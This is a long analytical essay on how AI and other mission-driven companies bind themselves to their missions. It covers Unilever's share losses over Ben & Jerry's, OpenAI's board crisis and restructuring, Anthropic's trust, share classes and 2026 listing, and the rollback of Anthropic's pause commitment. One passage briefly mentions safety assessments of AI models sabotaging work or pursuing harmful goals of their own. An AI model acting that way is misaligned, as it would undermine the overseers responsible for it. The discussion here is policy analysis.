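Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Gioino puts the loss higher, at $20bn to $26bn in the months after the announcement, with the shares down 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months. But Unilever had other bad news in those months.

| Date | News about Unilever | Share price that day |
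|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2021 | Ben & Jerry's announces that it will not renew the licence | Down about 1% (US) |
| 20 July 2021 | Reactions to the announcement | Down about 1.3% (US) |
| 22 July 2021 | Lower forecast for profit margins; more reactions to the announcement | Down 5.4% (US) and 5.9% (London) |
| 17 January 2022 | £50bn bid for GSK's consumer health business | Down more than 8% (London) |
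| 19 January 2022 | Unilever rules out a higher bid | Up 10.1% (US) |

The American figures for July come from Schofield's ruling. The shareholders in that case attributed the large fall on 22 July to hostile reactions from Israel's prime minister and from Texas and Florida. Unilever had also published its half-year results that day. According to Reuters' *Inflation Worries Overshadow Unilever’s Strong First Half, Hit Shares* (2021), rising commodity prices had led the company to cut its operating margin forecast from "slightly up" to "about flat". Nayar, who reported the London fall for Reuters, and Mellor (2021), in *Unilever is adding a new ingredient to its ice cream*, both blamed the forecast. The dispute may still have caused some of the drop, but daily prices cannot show how much.

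Unilever's shares fell by a total of about 2.3% on 19 and 20 July, before the results. The company was worth about $150bn at the time, so the fall amounted to about $3.5bn, without adjusting for movements in the wider market. That is more than ten times what Unilever paid for Ben & Jerry's in 2000, although the ice cream business had presumably grown since then.

The six-month figure is much weaker evidence, because it includes the fall after Unilever bid for the consumer health business of the British drug company GSK. Aripaka, Weir and Barbaglia (2022), in *Dove soap maker Unilever signals pursuit of GSK consumer arm; shares fall*, attributed that fall of more than 8% to investors' doubts about the offer. The fall took the shares to their lowest level in about five years, according to MoneyWeek's *Unilever slides and GSK bounces after GSK knocks back £50bn bid*. The American shares jumped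 when Unilever promised not to offer more (The Pharma Letter's *Unilever won't up bid for GSK consumer unit* (2022)), but on 20 January the London shares were still 6% below their level before the bid. The falls on the day of the results and the day of the bid compound to about 13%, which is a large part of any loss over the six months to mid-January.

The divestments can't explain much of the loss either, since $1bn is less than 1% of $150bn and other investors bought the shares. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, resigned. Jope announced his departure in September 2022, after the failed GSK bid and after the activist investor Nelson Peltz had joined the board. Peltz had told Jope to end the boycott. The fund manager Terry Smith had mocked Unilever's interest in social causes, but he also called the GSK bid a "near-death experience" (Evans, 2022, *Terry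 Smith and analysts let rip at Unilever*).

The dispute therefore probably harmed Unilever through lawsuits, distraction and a lower share price, but nobody has shown that it cost anything like $20bn.

### A board that could decide but not act

*Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It argues that the mission is in the weaker position, because a parent company with other motives can mistreat a subsidiary and nobody checks it. Schofield's ruling supports this reading. She found that the board "had no power to implement its own resolution", and that Unilever's executives had no reason to expect anyone to carry out the resolution against their wishes.

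Fried and Reiter concede in a footnote that the directors may have misjudged how much power they had. The directors could embarrass Unilever by announcing a decision, but they needed Unilever's chief executive to carry it out. Magnum also weakened their independence from the owner by rewriting the bylaws, though the courts could reverse that change.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI's directors controlled the whole company, so they had none of these handicaps. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded it in 2015 as a non-profit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations were too small for its plans. In 2019 the board moved the business and its staff into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1bn. The non-profit's directors, who chose their own successors, ran the subsidiary. OpenAI warned every investor that it would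 be wise to see the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

OpenAI also capped the profits of investors and employees at a certain multiple of what they had put in, with the rest going to the non-profit. Such a cap can reduce G, the gain from breaking a safety promise. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor has put in $1bn and the cap is ten times the investment. If a reckless launch would raise the investor's payout from $8bn to $30bn without the cap, the cap reduces the gain from $22bn to $2bn, because the payout stops at $10bn. But the cap does nothing if the launch would raise the payout from $3bn to $8bn, so it restrains investors only once the company is extremely successful.

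### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. Brockman, the sixth director, resigned in protest. The board said that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it. According to press reports, some directors also worried about how fast he was commercialising the technology. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors' real motives are uncertain.

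Microsoft held 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13bn, but it learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand and had no vote on it. It pressed in private for his return, and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, also campaigned for it. The board at first refused. On 19 November it appointed Emmett Shear as the new interim chief executive and told staff that the dismissal was the only way to defend the mission.

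Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues from OpenAI would join it, with Altman and Brockman leading a new AI research team. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to join them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace him. On 22 November the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive, and all but one of the remaining directors agreed to leave. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

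OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees stay. Shares normally discourage staff from leaving, much like the hostage in Raub's model, because an employee who resigns alone may give up a great deal. But once most colleagues are about to leave, the shares will lose most of their value anyway, so they no longer discourage anyone from resigning.

Microsoft's offer also weakened the board's case for holding out. When an executive accused the directors of letting the company die, one of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That might have been true if the work had ended with the company, but after Microsoft's offer, the same people would probably have continued it at a company where no directors were charged with protecting that mission.

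Fried and Reiter count this as the second case of double trouble because the directors nearly wiped out the investors, while Altman stayed and several people who cared about safety left. The investors were endangered more than harmed, since OpenAI's valuation later rose to several times its level before the crisis. The harm to the mission is hard to measure, partly because no one can know how careful OpenAI would have been if the board had not tried to remove Altman. Sutskever's departure fits the argument well. Fried and Reiter also count Murati among the more safety-minded, but her departure is weaker evidence because she had taken part in the decisions that kept the Superalignment team short of computing power.

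### Money with conditions, and the attorneys general

The new board came under financial pressure from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, which made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped subsidiary with an uncapped corporation. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have removed the cap and also ended the non-profit's control.

The plan needed the approval of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the states' chief legal officers, who supervise charities. Delaware had authority because OpenAI's non-profit is incorporated there, and California because the non-profit has significant operations there. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025.

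| | Structure of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Structure of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Non-profit's control of the company | Full | None, but a large shareholding | Appoints every director |
| Directors' duty on safety questions | The mission | Balance the mission, profit and other interests | The mission alone |

SoftBank got OpenAI to end the cap on investors' returns, but the attorneys general stopped the company from giving up the non-profit's control. Although investors had no votes on the board, they changed the company's structure because OpenAI wanted their money.

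The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and a right to more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation. Microsoft has 27%, and other investors, staff and former staff have 47%. Whether the non-profit gained from the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The following example assumes that the old caps would have allowed investors and staff $500bn in total, and ignores the right to extra shares and any stake the non-profit had below the cap. If OpenAI eventually pays out $600bn, the non-profit would have received $100bn under the old structure and receives $156bn under the new one. If OpenAI pays out $1tn, the non-profit would have received $500bn under the old structure and receives $260bn under the new one. The two structures give it the same amount at a total payout of about $676bn, so under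 these assumptions it gains from the exchange if OpenAI pays out less than that and loses if OpenAI pays out more.

### What the Foundation and its safety committee can do

The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can also remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation can choose their replacements. The Foundation can also veto changes to the company's stated public benefit, as well as certain major transactions.

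The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The attorneys general require the committee's chair to be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. They also require most of the company's directors to be independent of management.

OpenAI's charter goes further than the balancing duty in Delaware's law on public benefit corporations. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general define these issues to include every decision of the safety committee, so the committee has a lot of influence over when the rule applies. The charter also protects directors from liability for following it.

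These are strong powers, but Altman and all but one of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, so the Foundation is largely supervising itself. The safety committee's detailed powers are not public. Outsiders would probably hear if the committee halted a release, but they might never learn that it had approved a model it should have stopped.

Fried told Gioino that the new structure constrains the directors no more than the old one did in 2023. He thinks the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety.

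### Whether guardians are too strong or too weak

Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's guardians to do too little rather than too much over the next few years. OpenAI presumably chose the new directors partly because they seemed unlikely to repeat 2023. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would achieve less, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. The Foundation also has more money to give away when OpenAI earns more. But Fried and Reiter think the danger of guardians doing too much will grow over decades, because nobody can predict who will sit on the board. Unilever, for example, did not expect a fight over Israel when it bought Ben & Jerry's.

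Most of these reasons for calm also suggest that guardians are too weak, because they rest on a board's inability to replace staff and capital. At both companies, the guardians could take drastic action but could not get the people they depended on to go along with it. The safety committee's veto may be easier to use, because staff and investors are more likely to accept a delay to one model than the loss of a chief executive. But a committee that blocked every model would soon face the same threats as the old board.

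On another reading, the attorneys general supplied the enforcement that the board lacked. Schelling's house buyer needed a third party who would refuse to cancel his bet, and the attorneys general fill that role fairly well. They do not own shares in OpenAI or need its investors' money, and they refused to release the non-profit from its duty to keep control. They can intervene if OpenAI ignores their conditions or if the Foundation appoints directors who neglect the mission.

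This protection has limits. The attorneys general did not save the cap and, like the board, they cannot stop engineers from resigning. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will always have the will, staff or political influence to intervene. Fried also thinks OpenAI may ask them to relax the conditions if its structure lowers its share price in a stock market listing. Their authority over OpenAI comes from its origins as a charity, so they have no similar authority over a company that began as an ordinary business.

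Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued to enforce its original purpose, alleging that Altman and Brockman had breached a founding agreement. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, notes that both sides relied on the law of charities and corporations instead of appealing to Congress or the public. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, which supports the reason the board gave for firing him in 2023. The verdict left the attorneys general as the main outsiders who can hold the Foundation to its mission.

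Fried and Reiter expect competitors without guardians to take up any profitable project that a more cautious company abandons, so guardians at one or two companies would do little for the public, even if they used their powers perfectly. They also predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Sutskever and Murati both later founded their own AI companies, and Gioino reports that neither company has guardians.

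## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and its stock market listing

Anthropic is the third company on Fried and Reiter's list, and the only one of the three whose investors could remove the guardians. All seven of its co-founders came from OpenAI, where one of them, Dario Amodei, had written most of the charter. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not, according to TIME.

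Anthropic kept a conventional board and added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that would gradually gain the right to choose most of the directors. In November 2026 the company sold shares to the public with the trust still in place, becoming the first frontier AI company on the stock market.

### How the trust works

A trust normally holds property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, such as Anthropic's, which serve an aim instead of named beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the design as the company's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. The company can enforce the trust in court, and so can groups of stockholders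 who have held enough shares for long enough.

A special class of stock, Class T, lets the trust's trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors. At first they could fill one of five seats, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The five voting trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic picked the first group, and the trustees now choose their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. They get advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask the company for information, though it may withhold some, such as confidential customer data. The trustees own no Anthropic stock. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, is a trustee.

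The trustees were slow to use these powers. One trustee left in December 2023 and another in April 2024, and months later the trust had replaced neither. The last increase in the trust's board seats was due eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6bn, or in May 2027 if that came first. Anthropic had raised more than $6bn by 2024, but the trust's appointees did not form a majority of the board until April 2026.

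The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, as a company spokesperson explained in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It chooses directors, who supervise management. This extra step makes a sudden dismissal like Altman's at OpenAI less likely. But trustees who believe management has broken a safety promise can only replace directors and hope the new ones act.

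### The stockholders' power to end the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the trust or its rights. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers call "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment mattered more.

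Critics thought this might leave the trust with very little power. Amazon and Google owned large stakes, and Anthropic did not at first say how large the supermajority had to be. An activist investor could in theory buy shares until it reached the threshold, replace the managers with people who cared more about profit, and sell its shares at a higher price.

The company's certificate of incorporation, which anyone can get from the State of Delaware, gave the trust further protection by requiring that at least 75% of the board also approve any amendment that changed the trust's rights. On a board of five that means four directors, so once the trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to agree. But Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which is a separate document, and critics could not rule out that stockholders might weaken the trust through that agreement instead.

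Fried and Reiter's theory supports a more favorable view of the power to remove the trustees. If "double trouble" comes from guardians whom investors cannot replace, that power makes the arrangement workable.

Both views seem right about different situations. A high threshold protects the trust from one aggressive investor, while still letting stockholders remove trustees who have become erratic. A promise matters most when breaking it would make nearly every stockholder richer, but the threshold gives much less protection then, because even 80% or 90% of them may want to break it.

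### Five classes of shares

Anthropic rearranged these powers in the autumn of 2026, before it listed. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so ordinary shares would have left him and his co-founders in a small minority. The prospectus, which Anthropic filed in October, divides the stock into five classes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing describe them as follows:

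| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other holders | Yes | One per share |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon, and a charitable fund | Yes | None on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes the trust's directors |
| F | The seven co-founders together | No | 50.1% on general matters |
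| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain special matters only |

The founders hold Class F, which is a single share, through a company called Founder LLC. Its weight adjusts to the number of other votes, so Anthropic can issue as many new shares as it likes without diluting it. If the other shares carry A votes, the founders' share carries

F = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × A

or about 10.04bn votes against 10bn. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* points out, so their real majority is larger than 50.1%.

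Inside Founder LLC each founder has one vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can therefore decide how to use the share, although some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share is generally voted as the Class A holders have voted. Dario Amodei cannot control the company alone, unlike Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta with about 61% of the votes.

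One early worry about the trust has become less serious because Amazon and Google now hold stock without general voting rights and cannot use it to vote the trustees out. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, though, the shares generally convert to Class A and regain those rights.

### Who can overrule the trust now

According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three of the board's seven directors, and the stockholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Other press reports often credit the trust with four seats, which is less exact.

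Neither the trust nor the founders can therefore form a majority of four without the other's agreement. In a dispute, the director who already holds the seventh seat would have the deciding vote, and neither side alone could remove that person.

Nasdaq normally expects a company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board. Reuters reported, in an article that KSL carried, that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore legally allows a founder to help block the trust's choice of director.

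Fried, in DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, says that these changes "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally change how the company is governed. That seems a fair description of an ordinary year, when trustees and founders agree. But in a serious conflict the seventh seat could matter a great deal, because it is the difference between electing a majority and a minority.

Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through Class E, and they get those votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has given away most of her shares gains less from a broken promise than an outside investor with the same holding would. But she also works for the founders, so she is a less independent judge of a dispute between them and the trust.

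The arrangement changes if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, at the end of which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it and Class E expires. Class A holders then elect the directors the trust does not choose, and the board splits into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. The trust keeps its right to elect a majority.

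At that stage, investors could take back the trust's seats only with 85% of all Class A shares, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The rule counts all shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If holders of 90% of the shares voted, more than 94% of their votes would have to be in favour. The seven founders alone might come close to blocking such a vote. Their shareholdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7bn Class A shares, including some options, or roughly 13% of all the shares in issue.

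The power to end the trust survived the listing, but different people now hold it. While the founders stay, they share it with the employees, and outside investors cannot use it against them. After the founders leave, it passes to the holders of Class A shares, who must meet a very high threshold to use it.

### Protection from investors, and from the founders

The new structure protects Anthropic's mission very well from its investors. A fund that disliked a safety delay could sell its shares or complain in public, but it could not vote out any director if the founders opposed it. Being large would not help the fund much, because the founders have more votes than all other shareholders combined.

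The same structure gives the mission much less protection from the founders. Unlike Schelling's house buyer, the founders now hold much of the power to release themselves from their commitments. Glenn Davis, who directs an association of pension funds and other large investors, told DT Next that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". The trust cannot remove Dario Amodei from the board, because the stockholders elect him. It could dismiss him as chief executive only through the votes of its three directors and the holder of the seventh seat.

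In the Boston 25 News report, Stavros Gadinis, the law professor who wrote about Musk's lawsuit, similarly says that trustees who object to management's everyday decisions can only try to replace directors, and might not manage to replace more than half the board.

There is a reasonable case for giving the founders this much power. They built the company around safety, and without founder control, a listed company run by people with 2% stakes could face pressure from shareholders within a year or two. Founder control removes that pressure, but it does not reduce the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described, because the founders can still change their decisions when circumstances change. The arrangement therefore depends largely on the founders staying careful.

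Each founder holds roughly 240m shares, worth about $20bn at the offer price, so a decision that cut the share price by 10% would cost each of them $2bn on paper. But they have all promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and if they keep that promise, the personal loss falls to about $400m. The pledge works a little like OpenAI's old cap on profits, because it reduces what a founder can personally gain by taking a risk with safety.

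The listing does add some outside checks. Shareholders can now sue over the balancing duty if they hold at least $2m of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Gadinis also expects a listed Anthropic to disclose more, partly because the law requires it and partly because investors will keep asking. More disclosure would raise q, the chance of detection.

Neither the trust nor the founders' share protects Anthropic from its spending commitments. The company has committed to spending about $900bn, nearly all of it on computing power. The Business Times puts the amount due within a year at about $70bn, or almost $6bn a month. Anthropic would have to pay most of that even if it held back a new model for safety reasons and customers went elsewhere. In February 2026 Dario Amodei said that a company that buys computing power for tenfold growth and gets fivefold growth instead would "go bankrupt".

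The share sale left the company with a cushion of about $250bn in all, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*. This covers little more than a quarter of the commitments, and revenue has to pay for most of the rest. These contracts raise G in the earlier condition for keeping a promise. Some of the suppliers are also shareholders, and as suppliers they can put pressure on Anthropic without any votes.

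### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed most of this. It warned in the prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when that hurt shareholders in the near term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic wrote, in a draft Reuters saw in September, that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and that this could lower the value of Class A shares. Anthropic also told buyers that they could not change the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

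CNBC's account, summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, also includes warnings that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure could make an unwelcome takeover harder. Anthropic said the arrangement has no direct precedent among public companies.

These warnings are weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave. A company that meant to give up profit for safety would print them, but so would one with no such plan, because a warning in a prospectus helps protect a company against later claims that it misled buyers. In signalling theory, a statement that both kinds of company can make equally easily does little to distinguish them.

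Mowshowitz, however, reads the rest of the document as Anthropic's attempt to sound as much like a normal company as possible, playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He summarizes the business plan as depending on using AI to build better AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails at that. Investors could have read the warnings about the mission and still concluded that the company meant to race its rivals.

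### How investors responded

A week before Anthropic's listing, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Business Times. Anthropic had planned to sell 825m shares at $70 to $78 each but sold 980m at $83, raising about $81.3bn. *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session* (Ali, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26bn of Class N shares. The banks then took up their option to buy extra shares, which raised the public part of the sale to $93.5bn, the largest on record.

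Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and opened 34% above the offer price. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) put the company's value at the open at more than $2tn, counting all options. The shares lost the entire gain within four trading days.

| Date (2026) | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| October–November | Planned range | $70 to $78 |
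| 18 November | Offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November | First close | $97.17 |
| 23 November | Third close | $87.64 |
| 24 November | Fourth close | $81.91 |

Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* gives the closing prices for 19 and 23 November, and Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) gives the closing price for 24 November. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) quotes an analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery".

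The fall is not good evidence of what investors thought of the trust, because technology shares were dropping generally. On 24 November Nvidia fell nearly 6% and Anthropic fell 6.5%. Investors had also become more worried about interest rates and the cost of data centres. Nothing about Anthropic's governance changed between the morning of 19 November and the evening of the 24th.

### What the share price can and cannot show

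The sale succeeded, but the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that investors will pay full price for a company that has promised to put safety first, and that binding itself therefore cost Anthropic nothing.

A price combines everything that buyers expect, and the promise is only one small part of it. Let V be what a share would be worth if Anthropic had no public purpose, p the chance that the company one day sacrifices investors' money for that purpose, and d the fraction of the value that investors lose if it does. A buyer who cares only about expected returns would pay

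P = V × (1 − p × d)

At P = $83 and d = 20%, very different beliefs fit the same price:

| Chance that Anthropic makes the sacrifice (p) | Discount (p × d) | Value without the promise (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $83.84 |
| 10% | 2% | $84.69 |
| 50% | 10% | $92.22 |
| 100% | 20% | $103.75 |

Telling these cases apart would require knowing V to within a few dollars, and nobody knows it that precisely. In the week of the listing, three brokers set price targets of $120, $135 and $150, while Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued the shares at $77 (*Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*, Asianet Newsable). His earlier scenarios for the whole company ranged from minus $373bn to $4.04tn, with a central estimate of $1.475tn (*Anthropic IPO mega valuation*, Mint). A 5% governance discount on the central estimate would be about $74bn, a tiny fraction of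 that range.

Anthropic's growth makes the problem worse. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17bn, up from $1.4bn a year earlier, and investors who expect similar growth to continue may accept terms they would refuse from a slower-growing company. Paul Abrahimzadeh, a partner at an investment firm, told DT Next: "You have to own it. The question is at what price?"

The usual remedy is to compare the company with a similar one that has made no such promise, but no such company is listed. The next most valuable listed public benefit corporation, the software maker Veeva Systems, is worth about a thirtieth as much as Anthropic and does not build frontier models. Meta and SpaceX have shown that investors accept founders with majority control, but neither founder took that control to protect a safety mission. Their example suggests buyers may have priced Anthropic's founder share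 much as they would any other company's.

Buyers may also have thought p was low. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers in the months before the listing. He believed the company would choose safety over money and expected this to put some investors off. But few of the callers asked about the governance structure, presumably because they didn't expect it to matter much.

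High demand for the shares is also weak evidence about the promise. Only about 6% of the company was on sale, so a fairly small group of enthusiasts could set the price. Index funds may buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year because their rules require it, whatever their managers think of the trust.

The Class N sale gives slightly better evidence about the value of votes. The chip and cloud companies paid $83 a share for stock without general votes, the same price the public paid for stock with them. This suggests that an outside investor's vote at Anthropic was worth almost nothing, which makes sense if the founders can always outvote it. But these buyers also sell Anthropic its chips and data centres, so they had other reasons to invest, and their shares can regain votes if they are later sold. The comparison also cannot show how much the safety promise affects the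 share price, because the promise affects both classes equally.

Analysts have mostly described the discount without measuring it. In NDTV's *Ahead Of IPO, Top Valuation Guru Says Anthropic's Share Voting Structure Would 'Put Kim Jong Un To Shame'*, Damodaran called the voting structure a "value discounter". He later said it was "designed in hell for shareholders". He wanted to buy at a price well below his own estimate of the company's value. But he cut that estimate by about $100bn because of higher computing costs and more regulation, not because of the voting structure.

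PitchBook (2026), a research firm, came closest to putting a number on this. In June, before anyone had seen the prospectus, its analysts gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0. They thought the prospectus could lower it to 5.5 or raise it to 8.5, depending partly on whether the founders took control and the trust kept its status. The possible loss was five times the possible gain, so they evidently saw governance as mainly a risk. However, the score does not put a price on governance or separate the safety promise from founder control.

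The discount might even be negative, meaning that buyers would pay more for the shares because of the trust. Anthropic argues that safety and capability reinforce each other, and if the trust helps it recruit researchers and win cautious customers, the promise adds to V. The promise could also protect investors from a disaster that would ruin the company. If buyers did pay more, investors still could not tell from the price how the company would behave when caution became expensive.

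A better test will come if Anthropic announces an expensive safety delay on a day with no other important news. Researchers could then compare its shares with those of other AI companies over the next day or two. A similar comparison is possible for Unilever's shares in July 2021. Amodei talked about the pace of AI development on the day of the listing, but a first day of trading is too noisy to isolate the effect of a few remarks. Even a clear result would measure only how much investors disliked that particular delay. If the shares barely moved, investors might have thought the delay would cost little, or they might have already expected it.

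## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal in 2026

Almost nine months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it withdrew its best-known safety promise, which was to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them. The promise was part of a voluntary policy that the board could amend, so it lacked the protection that the company's certificate of incorporation gives the founders' votes and the trust's seats.

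### How the policy worked

Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy followed the if-then design described earlier, and Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 was for the models of the time and ASL-3 was for the next level of danger. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

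Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The promise covered training as well as release because thieves can steal a model before its release. Covering training also made the promise harder to keep, since a company that stops training falls further behind its competitors every month.

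### A wider escape clause

The promise always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, compares the clause's wording in the first two versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI would help to stop it.

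In October 2024 Anthropic made the clause much broader. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" measures. In that case Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

The second clause was more likely to be triggered than the first, because it covered something close to ordinary competition rather than a disaster that might never happen. If, hypothetically, five rivals each had an independent 30% chance of passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A clause that any single rival can trigger therefore makes a promise much weaker. Anthropic would also have had to judge whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent, usually without seeing them.

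Anthropic never used the clause. It rewrote the policy instead.

### Changes before 2026

Anthropic had dropped some promises before 2026. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards but without the promised definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the policy still lacked the "warning sign evaluations" that the original promise had also covered. The company's main list of changes did not mention that the promise had been deleted, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed the deletion.

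In that list, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it changed some of the rules it had missed. For instance, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The argument is reasonable, but the change also shows how easily a company can relax a rule it has missed.

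A more important change concerned AI that does AI research. By 2025 the policy had two thresholds for this, and a model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it removed the lower threshold and kept the higher one.

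### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now divides its safeguards into those it plans to maintain whatever other companies do and those it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

| | Version 2 | Version 3 |
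|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required for models above certain thresholds | Anthropic will keep or improve them, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | Dated public goals, which are not binding |
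| Overall level of risk | No regular public assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic lists the dated goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and promises to grade its own progress towards them publicly. It hopes that making the goals public will push it to do work it would otherwise put off. According to the roadmap, many of the goals need people in different departments to work together, which is difficult to arrange without a stated company priority.

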